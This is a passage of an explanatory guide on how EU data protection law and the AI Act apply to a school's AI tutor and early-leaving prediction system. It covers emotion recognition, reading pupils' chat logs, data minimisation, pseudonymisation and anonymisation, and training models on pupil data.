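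The example school's pupils sit their exams in a hall with a teacher present, so the pandemic argument doesn't apply to it. Even Bocconi now identifies students in paper exams by looking at a card (Bocconi, 2025), though it still uses LockDown Browser for exams on students' own devices in the classroom. A school could similarly block the web on exam laptops and leave the cameras off.

### The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions

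Face recognition can be lawful under the GDPR if an exception applies and the school proves that the use is necessary. The rule for emotion recognition is stricter. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. A pupil's or parent's consent doesn't lift the ban.

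The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Its definition of biometric data is wider than the GDPR's because it doesn't require that the data allow or confirm someone's identification. Using a classroom camera to estimate how many pupils are bored, without identifying them, can therefore break the AI Act even if the system processes no biometric data as the GDPR defines it.

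The European Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's banned practices in February 2025. They don't bind courts, but they cover several borderline cases. The table applies the guidelines and recital 18 of the Act to features a school might come across.

| Feature | Covered by the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A camera estimates pupils' interest and attention from their faces | Yes | The guidelines treat this as emotion recognition |
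| An exam program records where a pupil's eyes are pointing | No, if it does nothing more | Gaze direction alone is not an emotion |
| A tutor infers frustration from tone of voice | Yes | Voice features are biometric data |
| A tutor infers frustration from typing rhythm | Yes | The way someone types is a behavioural characteristic |
| A tutor infers frustration from the words typed | Not under the guidelines | The text is not biometric data |
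| A camera detects that a pupil is tired | No, if it infers no emotion | Recital 18 treats fatigue as a physical state |

A "no" in the table means only that this ban doesn't apply. Eye tracking still has to pass the GDPR's necessity test, and the AI Act separately classes systems that detect cheating in exams as high-risk.

The entry on text is the most debatable. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission limits the ban to systems that use it. The Commission bases this on the Act's definition of emotion recognition and on recital 44, which explains the ban by the weak scientific basis for reading emotions from biometric data. This is a sensible reading, but the Court of Justice hasn't confirmed it. It also leaves text outside the ban, which is odd because a pupil's words may reveal far more than their tone of voice.

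Under the guidelines, the exception for medical and safety uses is narrow. Medical use means something like a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing cheating. Suppliers will be tempted to label their products as safety tools, but general monitoring of stress or wellbeing doesn't qualify. A supplier would have a better argument for a voice feature that claimed to detect an immediate suicide risk, but the school would need strong evidence that it worked and that no less intrusive method would be enough.

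The AEPD's new guide for schools also treats emotion recognition of pupils as prohibited. Chiappe reports that this includes cameras that analyse faces and technology that interprets tone of voice.

### Reading pupils' conversations with an AI

A teacher with access to system A's logs can monitor pupils without any special software. The AEPD guide says teachers and tutors may not access pupils' private conversations with AI, even in personal accounts that the school provides. According to Chiappe, the AEPD considers it disproportionate to read them systematically and indiscriminately.

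This guidance comes from one country, but the reasoning should carry over. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that an employer's rules can't reduce an employee's private social life at work to nothing. It told national courts to consider whether the employer had given notice, how far the monitoring went, the employer's reasons for it and whether something less intrusive would have worked. Pupils are younger than employees and can't resign. Spain's AEPD principles on school platforms also stress that pupils and their families don't choose the platform, which calls for closer scrutiny.

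The hard part is deciding what counts as private in a tutor meant for schoolwork. A pupil expects the maths teacher to see the answers to a set exercise, but probably doesn't expect anyone to read a late-night exchange about whether to drop maths, even though the tutor saves both in one log. The example school should separate the two in the product, so that teachers see submitted answers but not the conversation around them. If there is a concrete reason to open a conversation, such as a pupil's report of a threat, a named member of staff can read the relevant part and record why. Pupils need to know this before they use the tutor.

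### A request to add distress alerts to system A

Suppose the school counsellor asks for a "wellbeing" add-on to system A. It scans every typed message and spoken question, estimates each pupil's distress and emails staff when the estimate is high. The counsellor has a good reason, since some pupils tell a chatbot things they would never tell an adult. The school can work through the request in this order:

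1. Establish what the feature analyses and what it produces. This one uses words and tone of voice, and produces a distress score for each pupil.
2. Remove whatever the AI Act bans. Scoring distress from tone of voice is general wellbeing monitoring, so the school has to refuse that part. The text scan can go on to the next step.
3. Check whether the feature identifies anyone by face, voice or fingerprint. It doesn't, because pupils log in with a password. If the supplier offers voice login as well, the school should decline, since the password is enough.
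4. Look for a less intrusive way to reach the aim, which is to get help to pupils in danger. The tutor could have a button that sends a message to the counsellor, written or approved by the pupil. This would miss pupils who reveal distress without asking for help, and they are the best argument for scanning.
5. Ask how often the alerts would be wrong. Suppose pupils send 20,000 messages a week, two of which reveal real danger. A scanner that catches both but wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 would produce about 22 alerts, only two of them real. Staff would read some 20 pupils' private messages a week for nothing, and might start to skim.
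6. Check whether national child protection law supports the scan. A general duty of care is unlikely to be specific enough.
7. Decide who will act on alerts at night and in the holidays.

On these facts the school should add the button and refuse the scan. If national law does support scanning and the supplier can show tested error rates, a narrower version would be easier to defend. It would look only for explicit statements of immediate danger, send the counsellor only that message, and keep no distress score. The school would have to complete an impact assessment before switching it on, and tell pupils plainly that software checks their messages and during which hours a person will respond.

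## Collecting less data and replacing names with codes

The example school avoids creating a set of sensitive data by refusing the distress scan. It should also ask whether each item the two systems still collect is necessary for its purpose, in that much detail and for that long.

### What Articles 5 and 25 require

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. Because data must be "adequate", a controller can also breach the rule by using too little, for instance by using a model to assess a pupil on data from one bad week. Under Article 5(1)(e), the controller must delete or anonymise the data once the purpose no longer requires identifying people. It may keep identifiable data longer for archiving, research and statistics, under safeguards.

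The Court of Justice has applied both rules to everyday practices. In *Mousse* (C-394/23, 2025), a French railway company made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" so that it could address them politely. The Court pointed out that the company could use a neutral greeting instead. In *Digi* (C-77/21, 2022), a Hungarian internet provider copied customer data into a test database to deal with a fault, and still had the copy about seventeen months later when an ethical hacker accessed it. The Court accepted that using data for such testing can be compatible with the purpose for which it was collected, but held that the provider could not keep the copy after finishing the tests and repairs.

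Article 25 requires the controller to put these principles into practice by building in safeguards, such as pseudonymisation, both when choosing a system and while using it. The choice of safeguards must take account of the risks, the cost and the state of the art. The controller must also ensure that the default settings allow only the processing needed for each purpose. This limit applies to the amount of data, what the system does with them, how long it stores them and who can see them.

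These duties bind the controller. Recital 78 only encourages software producers to help, so a school can't blame a supplier for bad defaults. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on Article 25, a controller that buys ready-made software has to assess it and switch off any function that lacks a legal basis or doesn't fit the purpose of the processing.

### Testing system B field by field

The test only works if the purpose is narrow, because "improving education" would justify collecting almost any field. For system B, the early-leaving score, the school could state the purpose as "to help form tutors notice, once a term, which pupils may leave school early". It can then ask what each field adds to that purpose, and whether a less detailed version, or one kept for less time, would be enough.

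The school has already removed the support records and reasons for absence because of Article 9. The table covers what a typical export from the school's records might still contain.

| Field | What it adds | What the school sends |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, photograph, parents' contacts | Nothing | Nothing; a code replaces the name |
| Date of birth | Shows who is old for their year, perhaps after repeating one | Year group, plus "repeated a year: yes or no" if that improves the score |
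| Sex | Perhaps a little | Nothing, unless the supplier can show a clear gain |
| Every test mark | A fall in marks is a useful warning | One rounded average per term, for three terms |
| Date of each unexcused absence | The number matters more than the dates | Number of unexcused days per term |
| Postcode | Partly stands in for income or ethnic origin | Nothing |
| Behaviour notes | Hard to know, and they may mention health or family | Nothing |

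The supplier should support its answers with test results. Suppose it has lawfully tested the model on 40 pupils elsewhere who left early. Using marks and absences, the model placed 28 of them among the highest scores. Adding postcodes raised that to 29. One extra pupil in 40 could be chance, and would be a poor reason to send the postcodes of 1,000 children.

The GDPR requires the relevant data to be identified before a supplier receives them, though the supplier may prefer to take complete files and use its software to select what matters. In a case about Meta's advertising (C-446/21, 2024), the Court held that a social network can't use everything it has gathered about a person without limits in time or distinctions between types of data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for companies that collect training data, lists several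 measures to take before collection, including considering synthetic data, defining precise criteria, mapping the data and filtering out unwanted categories. These steps are easier for a school than for those companies because it knows what its own database contains.

### Retention periods and default settings

The GDPR does not set retention periods in days or months, but national law often does for marks and pupil files. The periods below are proposals for the example school, each tied to a purpose.

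| Data | Why the school keeps them | When it deletes them |
|---|---|---|
| A: conversations with the tutor | So that a pupil can continue an exercise | 30 days after the last message, or sooner if the pupil chooses |
| A: submitted answers | Marking | When the time for disputing the mark has passed |
| A: login and security records | Detecting misuse | After 90 days |
| B: coded records at the supplier | Calculating the score | As soon as the school has received the scores |
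| B: scores | Prompting a tutor to look at a pupil's situation | When next term's score replaces them, and at the latest at the end of the school year |

Backups lengthen these periods. If the supplier of system A keeps backups for 60 days, a conversation that disappears from the screen after 30 days can remain in backups for up to 90 days. The contract should state the total period, including backups.

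Short retention periods can remove data that families and the school still need. A family may want to challenge a score, so the school should keep any disputed score until it has dealt with the dispute. The school also needs to find out whether system B works at all. Before deleting individual scores, it can record how many high-scoring pupils and how many low-scoring pupils left. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, an organisation using such a system will generally have to keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Those logs record how the system operated, so this duty does not justify keeping every word that pupils typed.

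Before the first pupil logs in to system A, the school should go through the settings under the four headings of Article 25(2):

- Amount: microphone, camera, location and access to the device's files are off, and the tutor receives an age band only if it needs one.
- Use: the tutor doesn't carry "memories" of a pupil from one subject to another, because over time these grow into a profile.
- Storage: the 30-day limit is already in place, so no pupil has to find it in a menu.
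- Access: teachers see submitted answers, and the conversation around them stays closed.

Some teachers will want the memory feature because an AI tutor can help more if it has a record of a pupil's trouble with fractions last month. The school can provide most of that benefit by storing only a short list of completed exercises, which pupils can see and clear. The tutor can use the list to resume where the pupil left off, without the school keeping a month of the child's questions and remarks.

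### When leaving out a field hides unfairness

Minimisation can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose system B receives pupils' postcodes but not their ethnic origin. Of the 1,000 pupils, 200 belong to an ethnic minority, and 150 of these live in two postcodes along with 50 other pupils. If the model adds risk points for living in those postcodes, the points go to 75% of minority pupils (150 of 200) and about 6% of the others (50 of 800). Because the school doesn't record ethnicity either, nobody can see this gap.

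Removing postcodes deals with this example, but other fields will still act as weaker substitutes for protected traits. Even the number of unexcused days may partly reflect illness, if parents of a sick child are slower to send a note. A school that deleted every field with some link to a protected trait would have no data left for its calculation.

It is better to separate the data used to calculate the score from the data used to check it for bias. Checking for bias is a separate purpose with its own necessity test. For disability, Article 4a of the AI Act may allow the example school to match the scores to its own records, count the wrong flags in each group and delete the matched file.

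Ethnic origin is harder to check, because the school would first have to collect it. Asking 1,000 families for it just to run one check is difficult to defend, and national law may forbid it. The school could instead ask the supplier for test results from places that lawfully hold such data. Some uncertainty would remain, because a model that treats groups equally in one town may not do so in another.

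### What counts as pseudonymisation

The school can now replace names with codes in the data that remain. Article 4(5) defines pseudonymisation as processing data so that nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information, which the controller keeps separately and protects. *Key takeaways and insights from the EDPB Pseudonymisation Guidelines*, by the law firm Stibbe, divides this into three actions: transforming the data, separating them from the information that would reverse the change, and securing that separation. It gives the example of replacing the full names of ten people in a company with their initials. This is not pseudonymisation, because a colleague can work out who is who without additional information. Recording a pupil as "L.M., class 8B" fails for the same reason.

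The main guidance, the EDPB's guidelines on pseudonymisation, is still a draft. The EDPB adopted the draft in January 2025, and the consultation page for *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) gives 14 March 2025 as the deadline for comments. The EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* (2026) describes work on the guidelines as ongoing, following a Court ruling in September 2025. Searches up to early December 2026 found no final version.

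The GDPR doesn't always require pseudonymisation. In a summary of its draft guidelines, the EDPB (2025) describes it as particularly useful for data minimisation and for data protection by design and by default. Replacing names with codes needs no separate legal basis, because the basis for the main processing also covers it. Coded data remain personal data if someone could use additional information to link them to a person, even if a different organisation holds that information.

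The draft guidelines centre on the "pseudonymisation domain", the people and systems that should be unable to tell whose record is whose. For system B, the domain is the supplier's staff and servers. The controller sets the domain's boundary, and *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) warns that more risk is likely to remain if that boundary leaves out hackers and other unexpected recipients.

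Boardman and Drake, in *What's in a name*, reproduce the EDPB's procedure. Applied to system B, it would run like this:

1. List the fields that identify a pupil on their own, such as the name, email address and pupil number, and remove them or replace them with a code.
2. List the fields that could identify a pupil in combination, and drop, coarsen or randomise them.
3. Decide how to generate the codes and which member of staff keeps the means of reversing them.
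4. Check that the remaining risk of someone in the domain recognising a pupil is insignificant.
5. Keep the coded records from leaving the domain, and keep identifying information, such as a class list, from entering it.

One of the EDPB's examples fits system B well. In it, a company runs a medical advice app, and its quality control division checks the advice using only coded data. If a patient needs a warning, the division sends the code and the message to another team, which looks up the patient. Similarly, the supplier of system B can return a list of codes and scores, and the school office can match them to names and pass each score to the right form tutor.

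### Lookup tables, plain hashes and keyed hashes

A lookup table is the simplest way to replace names with codes. *On overview of existing pseudonymisation techniques* (Drogkaris, 2021) shows one in which Mary Adams becomes 1 and John Brown becomes 2, while the rest of each record stays the same. Anyone who holds the table can turn the codes back into names. If a school numbers pupils in the order of its alphabetical register, anyone with a copy of the register can also rebuild the table, a risk that random codes avoid.

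A hash function can generate codes without a lookup table. It turns any input into a string of fixed length and always gives the same result for the same input, and there is no practical way to calculate the input from the result. Hashed pupil numbers are therefore easily mistaken for anonymous data.

However, anyone can hash a pupil number. If pupil numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million possibilities, so an attacker can hash every one and look for the results in the school's file. An ordinary laptop can make a million guesses a second, which is enough to recover the numbers of all 1,000 pupils in 100 seconds. If the first four digits are always the school's code, only 10,000 possibilities remain. Hashing names is no better, because the attacker can hash the names on a class list. *Pseudonymisation techniques and best practices* (2019), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency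 ENISA, lists these two methods as brute force and dictionary search.

Hashing can carry a high risk of identification, according to the page introducing *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019), a paper by the regulators AEPD and EDPS. The risk grows when the attacker knows what kind of number was hashed. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization* gives the paper's example of Spanish phone numbers from a particular operator.

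A common fix is to add a random string, called a "salt", to each number before hashing it. If the salts are stored in the same file as the hashes, they only slow the attacker down. With a different salt for each pupil, the attacker has to repeat the 100-second search up to 1,000 times, which takes about 28 hours.

A keyed hash, or message authentication code (usually HMAC), mixes in a secret key that never leaves the school. An attacker without the key can't calculate the code for any pupil number, so trying all 100 million is useless. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take around 10¹⁹ years. But someone who steals the key can again search all the pupil numbers in 100 seconds.

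| Method | What an attacker needs to reverse it | Use for the example school |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with random codes | The table | Good for a single export of 1,000 pupils |
| Plain hash of the pupil number | A laptop and a few minutes | None |
| Keyed hash | The key | Good for regular exports, since the codes stay the same without a stored table |

For one export a term, a table matching names to codes on a restricted drive is enough, and a school office is less likely to make a mistake with it than with a keyed hash. PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* notes that such tables can hold a lot of personal data and need secure storage. A large education authority that codes records for hundreds of schools has more reason to use a keyed hash.

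The school also has to decide when a pupil's code changes. Under the EDPB's draft, a person can keep the same code everywhere, have a different one in each context or get a new one for each transaction. The school should give the suppliers of systems A and B different codes for the same pupil, so that the two companies can't combine their records. For system B, new codes each school year would stop the supplier from building up a history of each pupil, as long as the school supplies the three terms of marks.

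### Pupils who stand out without a name

Even a code that can't be traced back to a name doesn't protect a pupil who can be identified from the rest of the record. For example, a file on 1,000 pupils might list their year group, sex and postcode. With 7 year groups, 2 sexes and 20 postcodes, there are 7 × 2 × 20 = 280 possible combinations, an average of about 3.6 pupils per combination.

The average doesn't show how many pupils have a combination that nobody else shares. If each pupil were equally likely to have any combination, about 28 would be alone in theirs. Real catchment areas are uneven. If 5 postcodes near the school have 170 pupils each and the other 15 have only 10 each, about 77 pupils are alone, nearly all of them children who live further away. Adding month of birth to the first example, where all combinations are equally likely, raises the number of combinations to 3,360 and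 leaves about 740 pupils alone.

Someone who knows that only one girl in Year 9 lives in a certain village can find her record and read everything else in it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted as a draft in July 2026, use a similar combination of details (sex, year of birth and shortened postcode). In one example, a research institute can treat its patient table as safe from such matching, partly because nobody likely to see the table knows who took part. A school doesn't have that protection, because System B covers every pupil and anyone who knows a pupil therefore knows they are in the file.

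Dropping the postcode leaves 14 combinations with about 71 pupils in each. But marks can identify a pupil too. Ten subjects marked from 1 to 5 allow almost 9.8 million different report cards. There is less variety in practice because marks in different subjects tend to rise and fall together, but many report cards will still be unique, and a classmate may well have seen one. Using a single rounded average per term therefore reduces both the risk of identification and the amount of data held.

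Data are anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the chance of identifying someone is insignificant in practice. Under the EDPB's draft, data can count as anonymous if no record contains a unique combination of values for one person, no record can be linked to others about the same person, and no one can draw specific and meaningful conclusions about anyone. Data that fail any of these three tests need further assessment. Anonymisation has to work for everyone in the file. If a recipient could recognise just the 28 isolated pupils, the school would have to treat the whole file as personal data unless it handled their records separately.

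A popular safeguard called *k*-anonymity ensures that each person shares the same combination of details, such as year group, sex and postcode, with at least *k* − 1 others. This prevents anyone from being singled out by those details, but it does not prevent every inference about them. For example, a report that all five Year 10 boys from one postcode have a high risk score still discloses each boy's score.

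Statistics can also reveal an individual's data. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers form one team and together earn €480,000. Anyone with both documents can subtract and find that the sixth earns €70,000. Counts of high scores by class, by sex and by month can expose a single pupil in the same way, so the school should publish few such tables and merge small groups.

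Many re-identification techniques already run on ordinary hardware, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make them faster and cheaper. So data that were anonymous when the school released them may later become personal again. Details of the draft may change, since it was open for public consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Berlin's data protection authority (Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte, 2026).

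### Why chat logs resist the method

The school can remove columns from system B's records, but identifying details can appear anywhere in a sentence in system A's logs. A pupil may write "my mum runs the bakery by the station", which contains no name but identifies the family to people in town.

Software that searches for names, phone numbers and addresses helps, but it will miss some. Suppose pupils send 20,000 messages a week, 200 of which contain an identifying detail, and a filter catches 95% of those. Ten messages would get through each week, or about 400 in a 40-week school year. The filter is most likely to miss indirect clues like the bakery.

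The code makes a pupil easier to identify because it links all of their messages. Each message may reveal too little on its own, but a football club, a sister's name and a hospital visit mentioned in separate messages will probably identify the pupil when combined. In 2006 the internet company AOL published some 20 million web searches by about 650,000 people, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon traced one of the numbers to a woman in Georgia from her searches. Giving each conversation a new code would weaken the link, but then the tutor couldn't connect a pupil's sessions.

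A more recent dispute over search data shows how unsettled the standard for anonymisation is. EU competition rules require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, and in May 2026 the EDPB commented on the Commission's plan for this sharing. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board called the click data highly unique yet accepted anonymisation backed by contracts. Under the EDPB's own draft anonymisation guidelines, a contractual ban on re-identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition and may only supplement technical measures.

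The EDPB's letter gives little support to a supplier that cites the Google case to argue that chat logs become anonymous once its customers promise not to identify anyone. The board's chair, Talus (2026), attached comments describing the measures as highly dependent on that case and possibly insufficient for anonymisation elsewhere.

The school should therefore treat system A's logs as personal data for as long as they exist. Replacing names with codes is still worthwhile, because a supplier employee who opens a log to fix a fault usually won't know who wrote it. But for free text, deleting the text early protects pupils better than any code.

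### EDPS v SRB: personal for the sender, perhaps not for the recipient

Suppliers sometimes tell schools that coded records aren't personal data once they reach the supplier. The leading ruling on this is *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), from September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It invited their comments and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Only the SRB could link the codes to names. Several people complained to the EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte. The EDPS agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

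The Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (CJEU, 2025), sets out three findings. First, a personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, and the EDPS didn't need to analyse its content, purpose or effects to establish that. A pupil's opinions in a chat log likewise relate to the pupil. Second, coded data may not be personal data for a recipient if the coding really prevents that recipient from identifying people. Third, the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the data are personal for the sender when it collects them. The comments were personal data for the SRB, so it had to mention Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify the people who had commented.

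In *Case C-413/23 P* (CJEU, 2025), the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back. It was applying the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) notes that the definition of personal data and the relevant duty to inform are identical in the GDPR. Chiara's *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (2025) calls the Court's approach "relative" because whether data is personal depends on who holds it.

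The example school can always match the codes to its pupils, so for the school the records are still personal data and all its duties continue. It must tell families which companies or kinds of companies will receive the records, even if those companies never see a pupil's name.

The supplier of system B also stays under the GDPR while it works for the school. According to the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines, data that are personal for a controller are personal for its processor too, because otherwise a controller could escape the rules by outsourcing. The school still needs an Article 28 contract with the supplier. System B's scores also come back to the school and affect particular pupils, and the EDPB considers data clearly not anonymous if someone is using them to evaluate or influence a specific person. Before the ruling, Stalla-Bourdillon made the related argument that the law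 shouldn't treat sender and recipient separately when results flow back to the original data.

The ruling matters most for a recipient that will use the data for its own purposes. Suppose a university wants coded records of former pupils to study early school leaving and will send nothing back about individuals. If its researchers have no reasonable way to identify anyone, the records may be anonymous for them. The records are not anonymous for them if the university is likely to pass the data to someone who can identify the pupils, such as a former teacher. The school would still need a lawful basis for preparing and sending the records, and an Article 9 exception if they included health data.

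Before relying on such an argument, the school should ask the recipient:

- Does it hold other data on the same pupils, for example because it also supplies the school's gradebook or email?
- Could it get the table or the key from the school, a sister company or a court?
- Who else will receive the records?
- Has anyone tried to identify pupils in a sample, and how many did they find?

If the answers are vague, the school should treat the data as personal for both sides. It also shouldn't tell families that coded records are "anonymous" or "de-identified", because the EDPB tells controllers to avoid these words while people can still be identified.

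### The attempt to redefine personal data

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have written this relative approach into Article 4(1). Information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could. The proposal also went beyond the ruling. Under the Court's case law, data can be personal for an organisation that is likely to pass them to someone who could identify the people concerned. Under the Commission's text, data would not have become personal for an organisation merely because a possible later recipient had the means to identify those people.

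The argument for the change is that a company receiving well-coded data would know its legal position and have a reason to ask for codes instead of names. But each company would first judge for itself whether the GDPR applied to it, and parents would have little chance of checking its answer. A company could also follow "pupil 7F3A" for years and treat the child differently because of the record, while claiming not to know who the child was.

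The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the new definition in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The National Law Review found "marked unease" in the opinion. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* suggests that this dispute partly explains why the EDPB's July draft discusses the ruling in such detail.

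The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position also keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. Parliament had not settled its position by late October, and the final negotiations can't begin until it does. The Commission's proposed definition could in theory return during those talks, but for now Article 4(1) and the Court's reading of it apply unchanged. A supplier that wants to keep coded pupil records for its own use, for example to train a model, has to justify doing so under those rules.

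## Deciding whether pupils' data may be used to train AI

A school that lets a supplier use pupils' data "to develop and improve our services" may be accepting several uses at once, including AI training.

### Four uses behind one phrase

The model behind system A, the chatbot tutor, contains billions of numbers called weights, which determine its answers. Training adjusts the weights, usually to make the model better at predicting the examples it receives. Running the model doesn't change the weights, so a supplier can run a tutor for years without training anything on pupils' conversations.

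The table applies the compatibility test for reused data (Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4)) and the lawful-basis test to a state school.

| Use of pupils' data | Compatible with teaching? | Lawful basis |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tool | This is the original purpose | Public task |
| Fix a fault | Usually, if the supplier uses only what it needs and then deletes its copy | Public task |
| Adapt the tool for this school | Possibly, if nothing less intrusive would do | Public task, if national law is clear enough |
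| Train the supplier's general model | No | Normally none |

Fixing faults is close to the purpose for which the data was collected, because pupils need a tutor that works. The *Digi* ruling on test databases supports this, provided the supplier deletes the copy once the fault is fixed. The supplier should use only the conversation the school reported, not a month of everyone's logs.

The supplier can adapt the tutor in two ways. It can give the tutor documents to consult, such as the maths department's worksheets, which doesn't change the model's weights or require pupil data. The supplier can also fine-tune the model, which means training a separate copy further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning on pupils' conversations could serve the school's own teaching, but the school would have to explain why examples written by teachers wouldn't work just as well.

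Adapting system B, the early-leaving score, would mean training it on the records of the school's former pupils. If 15 pupils leave early each year, five years of records contain only 75 early leavers. That is a weak basis for a model with many inputs, so it does little to justify keeping children's records for five years.

Training the supplier's general model on pupils' messages fails on almost every factor. Pupils wrote the messages to get help with fractions, not to improve a product, and the school told them to use the tutor. Some messages contain health information or stories about other people. One child's contribution is difficult to remove from the model after training. Replacing names with codes helps, but it doesn't make product development any more closely related to tutoring. In the Google dispute, the Danish authority rejected product development as a ground for passing on pupils'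 usage data, which reveal much less than conversations do.

Article 5(1)(b) treats further use of data for scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, if the safeguards in Article 89 are in place. A supplier might describe its AI training as scientific research to rely on this rule. The EDPB's consent guidelines limit the term to projects that follow the methodological and ethical standards of their field, so ordinary product development doesn't qualify just because it includes experiments.

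### Who could authorise general training

A state school can't rely on legitimate interests for its official tasks, and education laws rarely cover improving a company's products. The school therefore has no obvious legal basis for giving pupils' data to the supplier for training, even if the supplier has a strong interest of its own. France's CNIL said in 2022 guidance that a processor may reuse a customer's data for its own purposes only with the customer's written permission. Under the guidance, the customer must first check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

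Consent is possible in theory if the tutor works identically for pupils who refuse and nobody pressures families. But a pupil who agrees may write about a classmate who hasn't. Withdrawing consent also doesn't remove anything from a model already trained on the data, although the supplier must stop using the data for further training and may have to erase what it still holds. A school has little to gain from starting a consent scheme.

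A private school without a public task can consider relying on legitimate interests, and so can a company that offers a chatbot directly to children at home. The main guidance for them is Opinion 28/2024, which the EDPB adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. Like the EDPB's guidelines, it isn't binding.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

Models can memorise personal data from their training sets. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by suppliers, that the GDPR no longer applies to a finished model because it contains only numbers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could reproduce a real person's name, email address and phone number from its training data.

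In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. An authority has to assess each model, and two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by estimating what the data probably were;
- that someone could obtain such data through questions to the model, on purpose or by accident.

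The assessment of whether a model is anonymous covers all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. The developer needs evidence, such as records of how it selected and cleaned the data and results of tests against known attacks, including attempts to establish whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A model designed to reproduce information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates someone's voice, can't qualify as anonymous.

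The risk of someone recovering a pupil's data from a model depends on the type of model. If system B is a formula with a dozen coefficients, calculated from 40,000 former pupils, nobody is likely to recover one pupil's record from it. But some prediction methods store past records and compare each new pupil with the most similar ones. A supplier may call either of these "the model", although their risks are very different. A large language model fine-tuned on a few hundred pupils' conversations is particularly suspect, because the dataset is small and each child's way of writing recurs in it.

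An anonymous model can still have been trained unlawfully, because the supplier processed personal data to produce it. Whatever pupils later type into the model is also personal data.

### Legitimate interests in AI training

The EDPB accepts that training can rest on legitimate interests, and gives developing a chatbot that assists users as an example of an interest that may qualify. The developer must then pass the other two steps of the test. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* says this is often difficult in practice, even though EU and national authorities recognise AI development as a legitimate interest.

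At the necessity step, the supplier of system A would have to show that invented conversations, or conversations with paid adult testers, would not be adequate. This would be hard to show, although the supplier could reply that adults don't make the same mistakes as an 11-year-old. Some educational products probably improve when trained on children's own work. This is the best argument for training on that work, but it would justify using at most a limited set of exercise answers, not open conversations.

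The balancing step depends heavily on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used for training. Under the opinion, mentioning the training in a privacy notice isn't enough by itself to create that expectation. A developer can improve its position by masking personal details, waiting between informing people and starting to train, and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason. A child told by a teacher to use an AI tutor is unlikely to expect to be helping build the supplier's next product, and few 11-year-olds will find an opt-out.

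Opinion 28/2024 doesn't deal with special-category data or purpose compatibility. The EDPB has since addressed special-category data in its draft guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping, whose consultation closed on 30 October 2026. Web scrapers get no general exemption from Article 9, and a supplier with direct access to children's conversations is unlikely to be treated more leniently.

### When the supplier trained its model unlawfully

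A school that never allows training on its own pupils' data could still use a model that someone trained unlawfully on other people's data. The opinion distinguishes three situations.

If the company that trained the model also runs it, and the model still contains personal data, the authority has to judge case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the model was anonymous before anyone used it, the unlawful training doesn't affect whether later use is lawful, but the GDPR applies to any new personal data that users enter.

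A school is most likely to face the remaining situation, in which a controller other than the developer uses a model that still contains personal data. That controller should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. The EDPB mentions considering where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The assessment needs to be more thorough when the risks to people are higher. The controller can take into account a developer's declaration that its system conforms to the AI Act, but the declaration doesn't prove compliance with the GDPR.

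For system A, the school can reasonably read the developer's published information and search for rulings against it. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which is a good place to start. The school needs to question system B's developer more closely because the system produces a prediction about each child. An authority can fine the developer or order it to delete data or, if nothing milder works, the model itself. A school that depends on that model could lose its service in the middle of a term.

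### The Irish statement of 4 December 2026

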